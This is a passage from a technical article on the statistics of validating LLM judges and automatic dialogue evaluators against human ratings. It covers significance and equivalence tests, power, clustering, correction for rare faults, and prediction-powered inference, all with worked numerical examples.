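The best and second-best correlations for overall quality in DSTC12 were 0.377 and 0.312. Mendonça and colleagues don't report how closely the evaluators agreed with each other, but the test's result depends on it:

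| Correlation between the two evaluators | t for the difference between 0.377 and 0.312 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 2.43 |

The difference is significant only if the two evaluators gave almost the same scores, which is unlikely because they were different models with different prompts. *A Semantically Motivated Approach to Compute ROUGE Scores* (2017) notes that a small difference between two similar metrics can therefore be significant when a larger one between two dissimilar metrics is not.

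Ties for first place are common when researchers test whether the differences between metrics are significant. In one part of a 2017 competition for translation metrics, the organisers counted nine metrics as winners because no other metric had significantly beaten them, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019).

Williams's test often misses real differences between evaluators when the correlations are modest, as they usually are for dialogue. Deutsch and colleagues applied it to 231 pairs of translation metrics whose correlations with human scores averaged 0.9, and found 81 significant differences. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, they found three. They recommend a permutation test instead. Researchers put both evaluators' scores on the same scale, then randomly swap the two scores or leave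 them alone for each item, and recalculate the difference between the correlations. They repeat this many times. If the evaluators are equally good, swapping shouldn't matter, so the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.

### Ranking a few chatbots

At system level, the sample size is the number of chatbots. With only four, an evaluator that assigns scores at random reaches a rank correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six, because a ranking that is correct except for two swapped neighbours still gives 0.8.

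Trying many evaluators makes a lucky result much more likely:

| Chatbots | Chance that one random evaluator ranks them perfectly | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 35% |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 1% |

This is a further reason not to read much into USR's perfect rankings of four and five sources of replies.

Ji and colleagues compared automatic evaluators with their own human ratings of ten chatbots. The best version of FED had a correlation of 0.59 with the overall human scores, but with so few chatbots, the 95% confidence interval (by Fisher's method) runs from −0.06 to 0.89, which includes zero. BLEU-4's correlation was −0.88, with an interval of −0.97 to −0.57, so ten chatbots were enough to show that it ranked them badly. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the ten chatbots were five models, each with and without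 an invented personality.

More conversations per chatbot help only a little, because they make each chatbot's average more precise but don't add any chatbots. Deutsch and colleagues showed this with programs that summarise news. They calculated intervals for the system-level correlation from half of the programs and documents, then checked whether the correlation on the other half fell inside. When they resampled only the documents, their 95% intervals contained it 58–70% of the time. Resampling both documents and programs raised this to 82–98%.

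The better method produced very wide intervals. For a version of ROUGE tested on 16 programs, the interval for Kendall's tau was −0.09 to 0.84. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. ROUGE could therefore have put anywhere from 9% to 54% of the pairs in the wrong order.

### Replies from the same conversation

Researchers can make a validation set look large by counting replies instead of conversations. But replies in one conversation share a topic, a user and a style, so an evaluator that misreads one of them will probably misread others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in the evaluator's errors that comes from differences between conversations. With B replies per conversation, the sampling variance is larger than for independent replies by a factor of about

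1 + ρ(B − 1)

In Kamoi and colleagues' study, students marked 1,080 turns in 36 conversations of 30 turns each. If ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, and the 1,080 turns would give as much information as about 277 independent ones. The margin of error for an accuracy of 90% would be 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.8.

Longer conversations would hardly help. With 60 turns in each of the 36 conversations, the students would have had to mark 2,160 turns, equivalent to only 313 independent ones. However many turns they marked, 36 conversations could never be equivalent to more than 36 / 0.1 = 360 independent turns. Marking 15 turns in each of 72 conversations would be much better, since it takes no more work than the original design and is equivalent to 450 independent turns.

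The value of 0.1 is an assumption, which Anglin also used in simulations of texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals that accounted for the clustering contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled people but kept all their texts contained it only about 92% of the time. Resampling people and then each person's texts raised this to about 95%.

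Whole conversations can be clustered too, for example by user. Mendonça and colleagues list six participants for the 120 test conversations in DSTC12, so each may have held about 20. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 120 conversations would estimate an average about as precisely as 41 independent ones. In that case, the interval of 0.21 to 0.52 for the best evaluator is probably too narrow.

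### Rare behaviour

An evaluator can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it flags something. Suppose 2% of 10,000 conversations contain a fault, and the evaluator has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Fault absent | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are correct, or about 16%. If half of the conversations in a test set contained the fault, about 90% of the same evaluator's flags would be correct. For about half of its flags to be correct when only 2% of conversations contain the fault, it would need a specificity of about 98.2%.

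Proving such a high specificity takes a lot of harmless conversations. An evaluator that raises no false alarms on 30 of them could still have a false alarm rate of 12%. Researchers would need 183 in a row without a false alarm to show that the specificity is at least 98%.

If sensitivity and specificity are known, researchers can work backwards from the share of flagged conversations to the true share. Rearranging the earlier equation for the observed rate to find the true rate, p, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

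p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the evaluator flags 11.6% of the conversations, and the correction gives the true rate, (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for judge models, and an interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates.

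That uncertainty can be enormous. Suppose researchers know the sensitivity and the observed rate exactly, but estimate the specificity from 30 harmless conversations:

| False alarms among the 30 | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 86.7% | −2.3% |
| 5 | 83.3% | −6.9% |

A single conversation changes the estimated rate by about four percentage points. If the true specificity is 90%, researchers would find exactly three false alarms only 24% of the time. They would find four or more 35% of the time, which would put the estimated rate below zero.

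Lee and colleagues' formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. If n is the number of conversations scored only by the evaluator, m₀ the number of harmless conversations with human labels and m₁ the number of faulty ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[observed rate · (1 − observed rate)/n + (1 − p)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

At a prevalence of 2%, the specificity term has a weight of 0.98² and the sensitivity term 0.02², so almost all the uncertainty comes from the harmless conversations. With 30 harmless conversations, the margin is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 5,200. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot set of about ten conversations of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

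The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero when the evaluator is barely better than chance, so the division magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can then do more harm than good, especially when researchers measure the error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. In a test with biology questions, reusing error rates this way made the better of two models look worse, with an interval that wrongly excluded a tie.

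The same thing can happen with a human–human control. In the earlier example where people and chatbots flattered equally often, the evaluator's lower specificity for chatbots created a false difference of almost 10 points. If researchers correct both observed rates using the evaluator's error rates for people, they get 2% for people and 14.3% for chatbots, so the false difference grows to 12.3 points.

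### Power

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if there really is one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains it with two chatbots, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. A study that asks 100 people has a power of just over 80%, which is the usual minimum. One that asks 25 people has a power of about 30%, so it will usually miss the difference.

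A small study that does find a difference tends to exaggerate its size. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) have to choose B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in favour of B overstates the true 65%. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will think B is more popular than it is.

If an evaluator's true correlation with human judgement is 0.3, a study of 30 conversations has only about 36% power to detect it. The sample correlation must be at least 0.36 to differ significantly from zero, so any significant result will overestimate the true correlation. A study needs about 85 conversations to reach 80% power.

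For more complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers guess how large the difference is and how much raters and conversations vary, generate thousands of artificial data sets from those guesses, and run their planned test on each. The power is the share of data sets in which the test finds the difference.

They applied this to human ratings, using data from several large studies to see how much raters usually vary. They also looked at 117 comparisons of language systems at a 2019 conference, of which 69% used 100 items or fewer and 57% had three ratings per item. When ratings vary as much as they did in most of the large studies, three raters and 100 items are enough to detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when ratings vary little, this design will usually miss a difference of 0.2 points.

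### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

The smaller a validation study is, the less likely it is to find a significant difference between a judge model and a person, even when the judge model is much worse. Low statistical power therefore favours anyone who wants to show that the two are equally good.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) tested a chatbot that looks up short stories to make its invented personality richer. They took 20 dialogues and collected three next replies for each: one from this chatbot, one from a simpler version and the original human one. Traum and a master's student rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the source, and so did two judge models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and Traum then used Williams's test to compare correlations between the ratings on 40 replies, apparently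 the two machine-written ones from each dialogue. The differences were not significant, so they concluded that the human and model evaluations were "statistically indistinguishable".

These are the correlations between raters that they compared:

| | With the first person | With the second person |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 0.487 | 0.552 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.571 | 0.309 |

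One of the differences was significant in the paper's own results. DeepSeek-R1 agreed less with the second person than the first person did (p = 0.035). Williams's formula gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the published correlations, so the result is borderline, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and the first person are equally good.

The results for ChatGPT-o1 look better but prove little. Its agreement with the first person was 0.068 lower than the second person's. Williams's formula gives a standard error of about 0.13 for this difference, so the 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.32. The judge model could be somewhat better than a person or far worse. The true interval is probably wider, because the 40 replies come from only 20 dialogues.

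The same 40 replies were enough to show a larger difference. In three of four comparisons, the judge models agreed with a person significantly better than BLEU did. The study therefore supports preferring these judge models to BLEU, but not replacing people with them.

To show that a judge model is about as good as a person, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then assume the true difference is at least that large and look for evidence against that assumption. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against the judge model being worse by at least the margin and one against it being better by at least the margin. Both must be significant at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

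To pass the test with a margin of 0.10, the 90% interval for the difference between ChatGPT-o1 and the second person would have to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. It runs from −0.15 to 0.28, so the test fails. If the true difference were zero and the correlations were similar, researchers would need about 550 independent replies for an 80% chance of passing.

They could leave out the second test if they only want to know whether the judge model is worse than a person, which would reduce the number to about 400. Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing human annotators works this way, with ε as the margin. The margin should depend on how the evaluator will be used. A correlation 0.10 lower than a person's may be acceptable for comparing versions of a chatbot during development, but too low for deciding which conversations a safety team reads.

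## Combining a few human labels with many automatic scores

Most researchers use human labels only to show that the evaluator agrees well enough with people. They then set the labels aside and analyse the automatic scores as if people had given them. Researchers can instead keep the labels in the analysis and use them to correct the result. This takes no extra labelling, as long as people labelled a random sample of the conversations.

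Agreement with human labels is weak grounds for trusting an evaluator's scores, because it measures how often the evaluator is wrong but not in which direction. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's conversations contain flattery, and the evaluator gives the same label as people on 90% of all conversations. It will report a rate of 22% if all its errors are false alarms, and 2% if they are all missed cases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an evaluator with an agreement rate of r can be wrong about the overall rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, two chatbots would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to guarantee that the evaluator ranks them correctly.

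Automatic scores can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge model marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it judges gets the same questions right as the judge, plus a few more. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so the best model comes last.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to correct a large set of machine predictions with a small set of reliable measurements. Survey statisticians already used the version for averages, which they call the difference estimator. People rate n randomly chosen conversations, and the evaluator scores both these and N others. If Y is a human rating and f an automatic score, the corrected average is

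estimate = (1/N) · Σ fⱼ − (1/n) · Σ (fᵢ − Yᵢ)

The first sum covers the N conversations that only the evaluator scored, and the second covers the n that people rated too. The first term is therefore the evaluator's average, and the second is the amount by which it overrates conversations. Here is an invented example with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Number of conversations | Evaluator's average | Human average |
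|---|---|---|---|
| Scored only by the evaluator | 1,000 | 3.9 | unknown |
| Also rated by people | 50 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

On the 50 conversations with both scores, the evaluator's scores average 0.4 points higher than the human ratings. Subtracting this from the evaluator's average of 3.9 over all conversations gives an estimate of 3.5. This is slightly lower than the human average of 3.6 because the evaluator scored the 50 conversations a little higher than the rest, which suggests they were slightly better. The estimate uses the human ratings to correct the evaluator's bias and the automatic scores to correct some of the sampling error from having so few human ratings.

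The 95% confidence interval has to allow for chance in both terms:

estimate ± 1.96 · √(s²_diff / n + s²_f / N)

s_diff is the standard deviation of the differences between automatic and human scores, and s_f is the standard deviation of the automatic scores. If s_diff is 0.8 and both the human and the automatic scores have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 0.23. The 50 human ratings alone would give a margin of 0.28. The 1,000 automatic scores alone would give a margin of 0.06, but the interval would be centred on the wrong value, 3.9.

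The same formula works for labels if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, since the average is then the share of conversations with the label. But the correction can make the estimate less precise when the fault is rare. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations and the evaluator has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the human labels have a standard deviation of 0.14, while the differences between the human and automatic labels have one of 0.30. The corrected estimate would therefore have more than twice the margin of error of the human labels alone.

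*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the automatic scores a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ · (evaluator's average on the other conversations − its average on the rated ones)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the evaluator. The best value is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

The correlation is high when the automatic scores rise and fall with the human ratings. It is about 0.15 for the rare fault. In the example with ratings, it is about 0.65, which reduces the margin from 0.23 to 0.21.

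### False positives at high agreement

Ian Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares corrected and uncorrected results for nine common statistical tests. In the main simulations, there was no true difference between the groups, and the simulated evaluator made various combinations of random and systematic errors. A sound test should find a significant difference in about 5% of these runs. Tests on the raw automatic scores found one in 15–17% of runs on average, compared with 4–5% for tests with prediction-powered corrections.

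For most measures of agreement on five-point ratings, including weighted kappa, the uncorrected tests gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers would call excellent. The false positive rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

A small consistent bias can cause this. Take two groups of 1,000 conversations of equal quality, with human ratings that have a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores one group 0.1 points too high and also makes random errors:

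| Standard deviation of the random errors | Correlation with human ratings within each group | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 52% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 61% |

Large random errors lower the correlation, but they also hide the bias. When the errors are smaller, the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the bias, and the researcher mistakes it for a difference between the groups. Adding conversations also makes false positives more likely. With 10,000 in each group, the evaluator with a correlation of 0.89 would produce one almost every time.

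In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores, the risk rose steadily with the correlation, as it does in this table. On five-point ratings, it fell again near perfect agreement, probably because rounding to a whole number removes a bias of less than half a point when random errors are very small. On a seven-point scale, where half a point matters less, the risk peaked at 0.92–0.95. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

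These results depend on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate. The main ones were shifts of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30 standard deviations. They caused false positives only if they differed between the groups, because an equal bias in both cancels out. An evaluator with only random errors kept to the normal false-positive rate of 5%. The detailed simulations also held the bias fixed while changing the random errors, whereas in practice an evaluator that agrees better with people may well have a smaller bias too. So although even very good agreement doesn't rule out a harmful bias, the peak doesn't mean that a worse evaluator would be safer.

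Arawjo also tested real judge models on four collections with human labels. The uncorrected tests gave false positives in 57–97% of runs, and the corrected ones in 4–6%. The uncorrected rate is much higher than a normal study would produce, because a different judge model scored each group.

### A false finding about essays

One of Arawjo's examples shows how this could happen to a careful researcher. It uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and the average for each topic was between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5. In the example, a hypothetical researcher doesn't have these scores and wants to know whether quality differs by topic.

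Six judge models from different companies scored the essays, using examples that experts had rated, and the researcher averaged their scores. To validate the averages, the researcher obtained human ratings for 30 random essays on each topic. The weighted kappa was 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale. The researcher then ran a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others, and found a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.00019).

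The same test on the trained raters' scores found no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judge models scored essays about being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points lower. When the researcher used the 120 human ratings to correct the test, and not just to calculate kappa, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of essays for human rating. The corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance. The uncorrected test gave the same wrong result every time, because it doesn't depend on which essays are selected.

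The example used essays rather than dialogues, and Arawjo picked the four topics because their true averages were so close. It therefore shows that a normal validation can miss a false finding, but not how often this happens in studies of chatbots.

A bias can also hide a real difference. In an example with artificial data, a new prompt improved a program's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The judge model gave longer feedback higher scores, so its scores showed no improvement. Correcting them with human ratings of 15 pieces of feedback from each version gave a difference of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, so the usual validation would not have revealed the problem.

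### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without any automatic scores. To calculate it, split the variation in the human ratings into two parts. The evaluator's scores predict a share ρ² of it, where ρ is their correlation with the human ratings. All N automatic scores help to estimate this part, but only the n human ratings help with the rest. If the human ratings have a variance of σ², the variance of the corrected average is

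σ² · [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Here N is the total number of conversations, including those that people rated. An average of n_eff human ratings alone has a variance of σ²/n_eff, so

n_eff = n / [1 − ρ² · (1 − n/N)]

With 30 human labels, 300 automatic scores and a squared correlation of 0.4, this is 30 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 47. The automatic scores are worth 17 extra human ratings. This is what 30 labels are worth with other evaluators:

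| Correlation | Squared correlation | With 300 automatic scores | With unlimited automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.77 | 0.6 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 107 | 150 |

Collecting more automatic scores soon stops helping, because they can't reduce the uncertainty from variation in the human ratings that the evaluator doesn't predict. Arawjo recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the automatic scores and the human ratings, and relying on the human ratings alone if it is below about 0.2.

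Many dialogue evaluators don't reach that level. The best evaluator of overall quality in DSTC12 had a rank correlation of 0.377. If its Pearson correlation was similar, it would make 30 human labels as informative as about 34. Under the same assumption, Claude Opus 5, with a rank correlation of 0.74 in the voice benchmark, would make them as informative as about 59.

For a comparison between groups, ρ has to be the correlation within each group. Pooling the groups inflates the correlation, which would overstate the effective sample size.

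### Choosing the conversations to label

The correction assumes that the evaluator makes the same kinds of errors on the labelled conversations as on the rest, so people have to label a random sample from each group. If they label only suspicious conversations, or leave out ambiguous ones as the researchers did in the four-country study of ChatGPT use, the correction will be wrong for the unlabelled conversations. When Arawjo simulated non-random samples of labels, the corrected tests still gave only 5–6% false positives on average, but one test reached 59% in its worst scenario.

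The correction also needs labels that the researchers did not use to improve the evaluator. If they adjust the judge model's prompt until it agrees with people on 30 conversations, its errors on those 30 will be smaller than its errors elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Even an informal change to the prompt after reading the disagreements causes this problem.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per group and sets 15 as the minimum. These numbers are meant to keep the correction stable, but they don't guarantee a precise answer. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an effective sample size of 47 still gives a margin of error of 0.29 points. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 30 will contain no cases of it more than half the time.

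### Planning the number of human ratings

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings researchers need to reach the precision they want. The automatic evaluator first scores every conversation, and people then rate a random subset. The researchers use the automatic scores to predict a human rating for every conversation, and use the real ratings to correct those predictions. They weight each real rating by the inverse of the conversation's chance of selection, so a rated conversation that had a 10% chance counts as ten.

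Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust, because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Here the researchers set the probabilities themselves, so a bad evaluator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Let n* be the number of ratings that the study would need if people did all the work. With the same chance of selection for every conversation, Kim's equation simplifies to

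1/n* = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

This is the formula for effective sample size in another form, and solving it for n gives

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

If automatic scores and human ratings have a squared correlation of 0.7, researchers with 2,000 automatic scores need about 65 human ratings (0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035)) to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. With 400 automatic scores, they need about 92. Even with unlimited automatic scores, they need n* · (1 − ρ²) = 200 · 0.3 = 60.

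A squared correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for dialogue because it requires a correlation of 0.84. If the squared correlation were 0.4, the same study would need 125 human ratings.

Researchers have to estimate the correlation before they collect the labels, usually from a pilot study. If they plan for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, their 65 ratings will be worth about 106 instead of 200. A small pilot makes this mistake likely. If a pilot of 30 dialogues finds a correlation of 0.50, the true squared correlation could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or checking the result for a range of values.

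### Spending labels where the evaluator is weak

An evaluator may predict people's ratings well for some kinds of conversation and badly for others. Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference between aspects of empathy. Human ratings are more useful where the evaluator predicts badly. Kim gives an example with two types of 500 items each, where the squared correlations between automatic scores and human ratings are 0.8 and 0.3. The fewest human ratings needed to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone is 94, with 33 for the first type and 61 for the second.

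Kim compares the best plan with one that puts most of the ratings where the evaluator is already good, which needs 195 ratings. But that plan is unusually poor. Sampling both types at the same rate would need about 101, so the best plan saves only seven or eight ratings. The saving was also modest in Kim's other comparisons. It reached 12.9% when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

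Unequal sampling can help much more when researchers are looking for a rare fault. In the earlier example of a fault in 2% of 10,000 conversations, 180 of the 1,160 flagged conversations contain it, but only 20 of the 8,840 others do. A random sample of 400 conversations would consist mostly of unflagged ones, which nearly all turn out to be harmless. Labelling 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations is much more informative:

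| How researchers use 400 human labels | Margin of error for the rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 1.4 points |
| Random sample, corrected with the automatic labels | 1.3 points |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged | 0.8 points |

The researchers then have to weight the two rates by each group's share of the total, 11.6% and 88.4%. The raters shouldn't know which conversations the evaluator flagged.

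The unflagged group is the weak point, because finding even one missed case among the 200 would raise the estimated rate by 0.44 points. People will usually find none, so this group needs a Wilson interval rather than the textbook one.

### How much a judge model can save

An evaluator can agree with people on most conversations and still save very little human labelling. The one in the last example gives the right label for 90% of conversations, but the squared correlation between its labels and people's is only 0.12. Adding its labels to 100 human labels from a random sample gives an estimate about as precise as 114 human labels would give alone.

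Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for yes-or-no judgements such as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. If the judge model agrees with the true labels no more often than the judged model gets a good result, the squared correlation between the automatic and true labels can't be above 0.5. Any number of automatic labels can then at most double the effective number of human labels. No other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples.

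If a chatbot behaves well in 98% of conversations, a judge model would have to agree with people on more than 98% of them to pass this limit. This is demanding, because a program that called every conversation harmless would already agree with them on 98%. As chatbots improve, it becomes harder for a judge model to save much human work.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible saving with models from 2023 and 2024. When GPT-4 judged the chatbots in MT-Bench, it nearly doubled the value of the expert labels for some chatbots but never fully doubled it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the saving exceeded this twofold limit only when the best models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using probabilities to represent a judge's uncertainty increased the saving somewhat, and Llama-3.1-405B then slightly exceeded the limit when judging Llama-3-70B, a model only 5%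 less accurate.

The limit depends on how good the judge is compared with the model it judges, so newer judge models don't remove it. A judge can save more human labelling if judging is easier than the task itself. For example, noticing that a reply ignores the user's question may be easier than writing a good reply. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the judged model, it can at most quadruple the value of the human labels. Unequal sampling can also overcome the limit. Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations made the 400 labels in the table worth about 1,100 labels on randomly chosen conversations.

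### Problems with very few labels

*PPI++* describes its intervals as ones that "always improve on classical intervals", meaning those from human labels alone. This holds for large samples. With few labels, the weight λ is itself a rough estimate, and a bad weight can make the result worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this happens. If the scores follow a bell curve and the number of automatic scores is unlimited, the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation is above

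1 / √(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.28 for 15 labels, 0.19 for 30 and 0.10 for 102. Most useful evaluators pass it, but passing it only means the automatic scores do no harm on average.

Using the same labels to set the weight and compute the final estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues propose splitting the labels into two halves, using each half to set the weight for an estimate from the other half, and averaging the two estimates. This removes the bias, but each weight depends on half as many labels. With 30 labels, the correlation has to be above 0.28 instead of 0.19.

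In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) studied the same problem with real data, including more than 50,000 language model answers that people had marked as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew a few labelled answers and 1,000 others, and compared each estimate of the refusal rate with the true rate. Across their data sets, the weighted method was sometimes less accurate than the human labels alone when there were very few labels. Their main remedy adds a constant to the denominator of λ, which pulls the weight towards zero and makes extreme values less likely.

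That also loses some of the benefit of a good evaluator. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, instead resamples the labelled items to see how often the evaluator appears useful, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the weight. This approach has slightly less statistical power when the evaluator is very good.

### Comparing human and chatbot conversations

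To compare chatbots with a human control, researchers need a separate correction for each group, because the evaluator may make different errors on the two kinds of conversation. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 conversations that only the evaluator scored and 100 that people rated as well:

| | Chatbot conversations | Human conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's average | 4.2 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
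| Average overrating on the 100 labelled conversations | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Corrected average | 3.7 | 3.8 | −0.1 |

If the automatic scores have a standard deviation of 1, the uncorrected difference is 0.3 with a margin of 0.09, which looks like clear evidence that the chatbots are better. If the differences between automatic and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, the corrected difference is −0.1 with a margin of 0.24, so the data don't show which group is better.

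Researchers would not have discovered this by labelling only one group. If they had labelled only the human conversations, they would have subtracted 0.1 from both averages and still found a difference of 0.3. The difference would also have stayed the same if they had labelled both groups but subtracted the overall average error of 0.3 from each average.

Comparing two groups takes many human labels because the uncertainties of both corrections add up. In this example, a margin of 0.1 points would require about 530 human ratings in each group, even with 10,000 automatic scores per group.

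Splitting the labels equally is usually fine, even if the evaluator is much worse on one group. In Lu and colleagues' negotiation exercise, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for human-written replies and about 0 for machine-written ones. If these were the true correlations and both kinds of reply varied equally in quality, the best split of 200 labels would be about 87 for human-written replies and 113 for machine-written ones, which is hardly more precise than 100 for each. The automatic scores would add nothing for the machine-written replies, so the estimate of their quality would depend entirely on the human ratings.

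If the two groups respond to the same opening messages, people should rate both responses to each selected message. Researchers can then analyse the difference in score within each pair, which removes the variation caused by some messages being harder to answer. The relevant correlation is then between the automatic and human differences in score, because an evaluator can be good at recognising difficult messages and still be poor at telling which of two responses is better.

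The correction brings the result closer to what human raters would say, including their mistakes. If raters recognise the chatbots and mark them down for it, the corrected comparison will have the same bias. The correction also can't make up for a poorly matched control.
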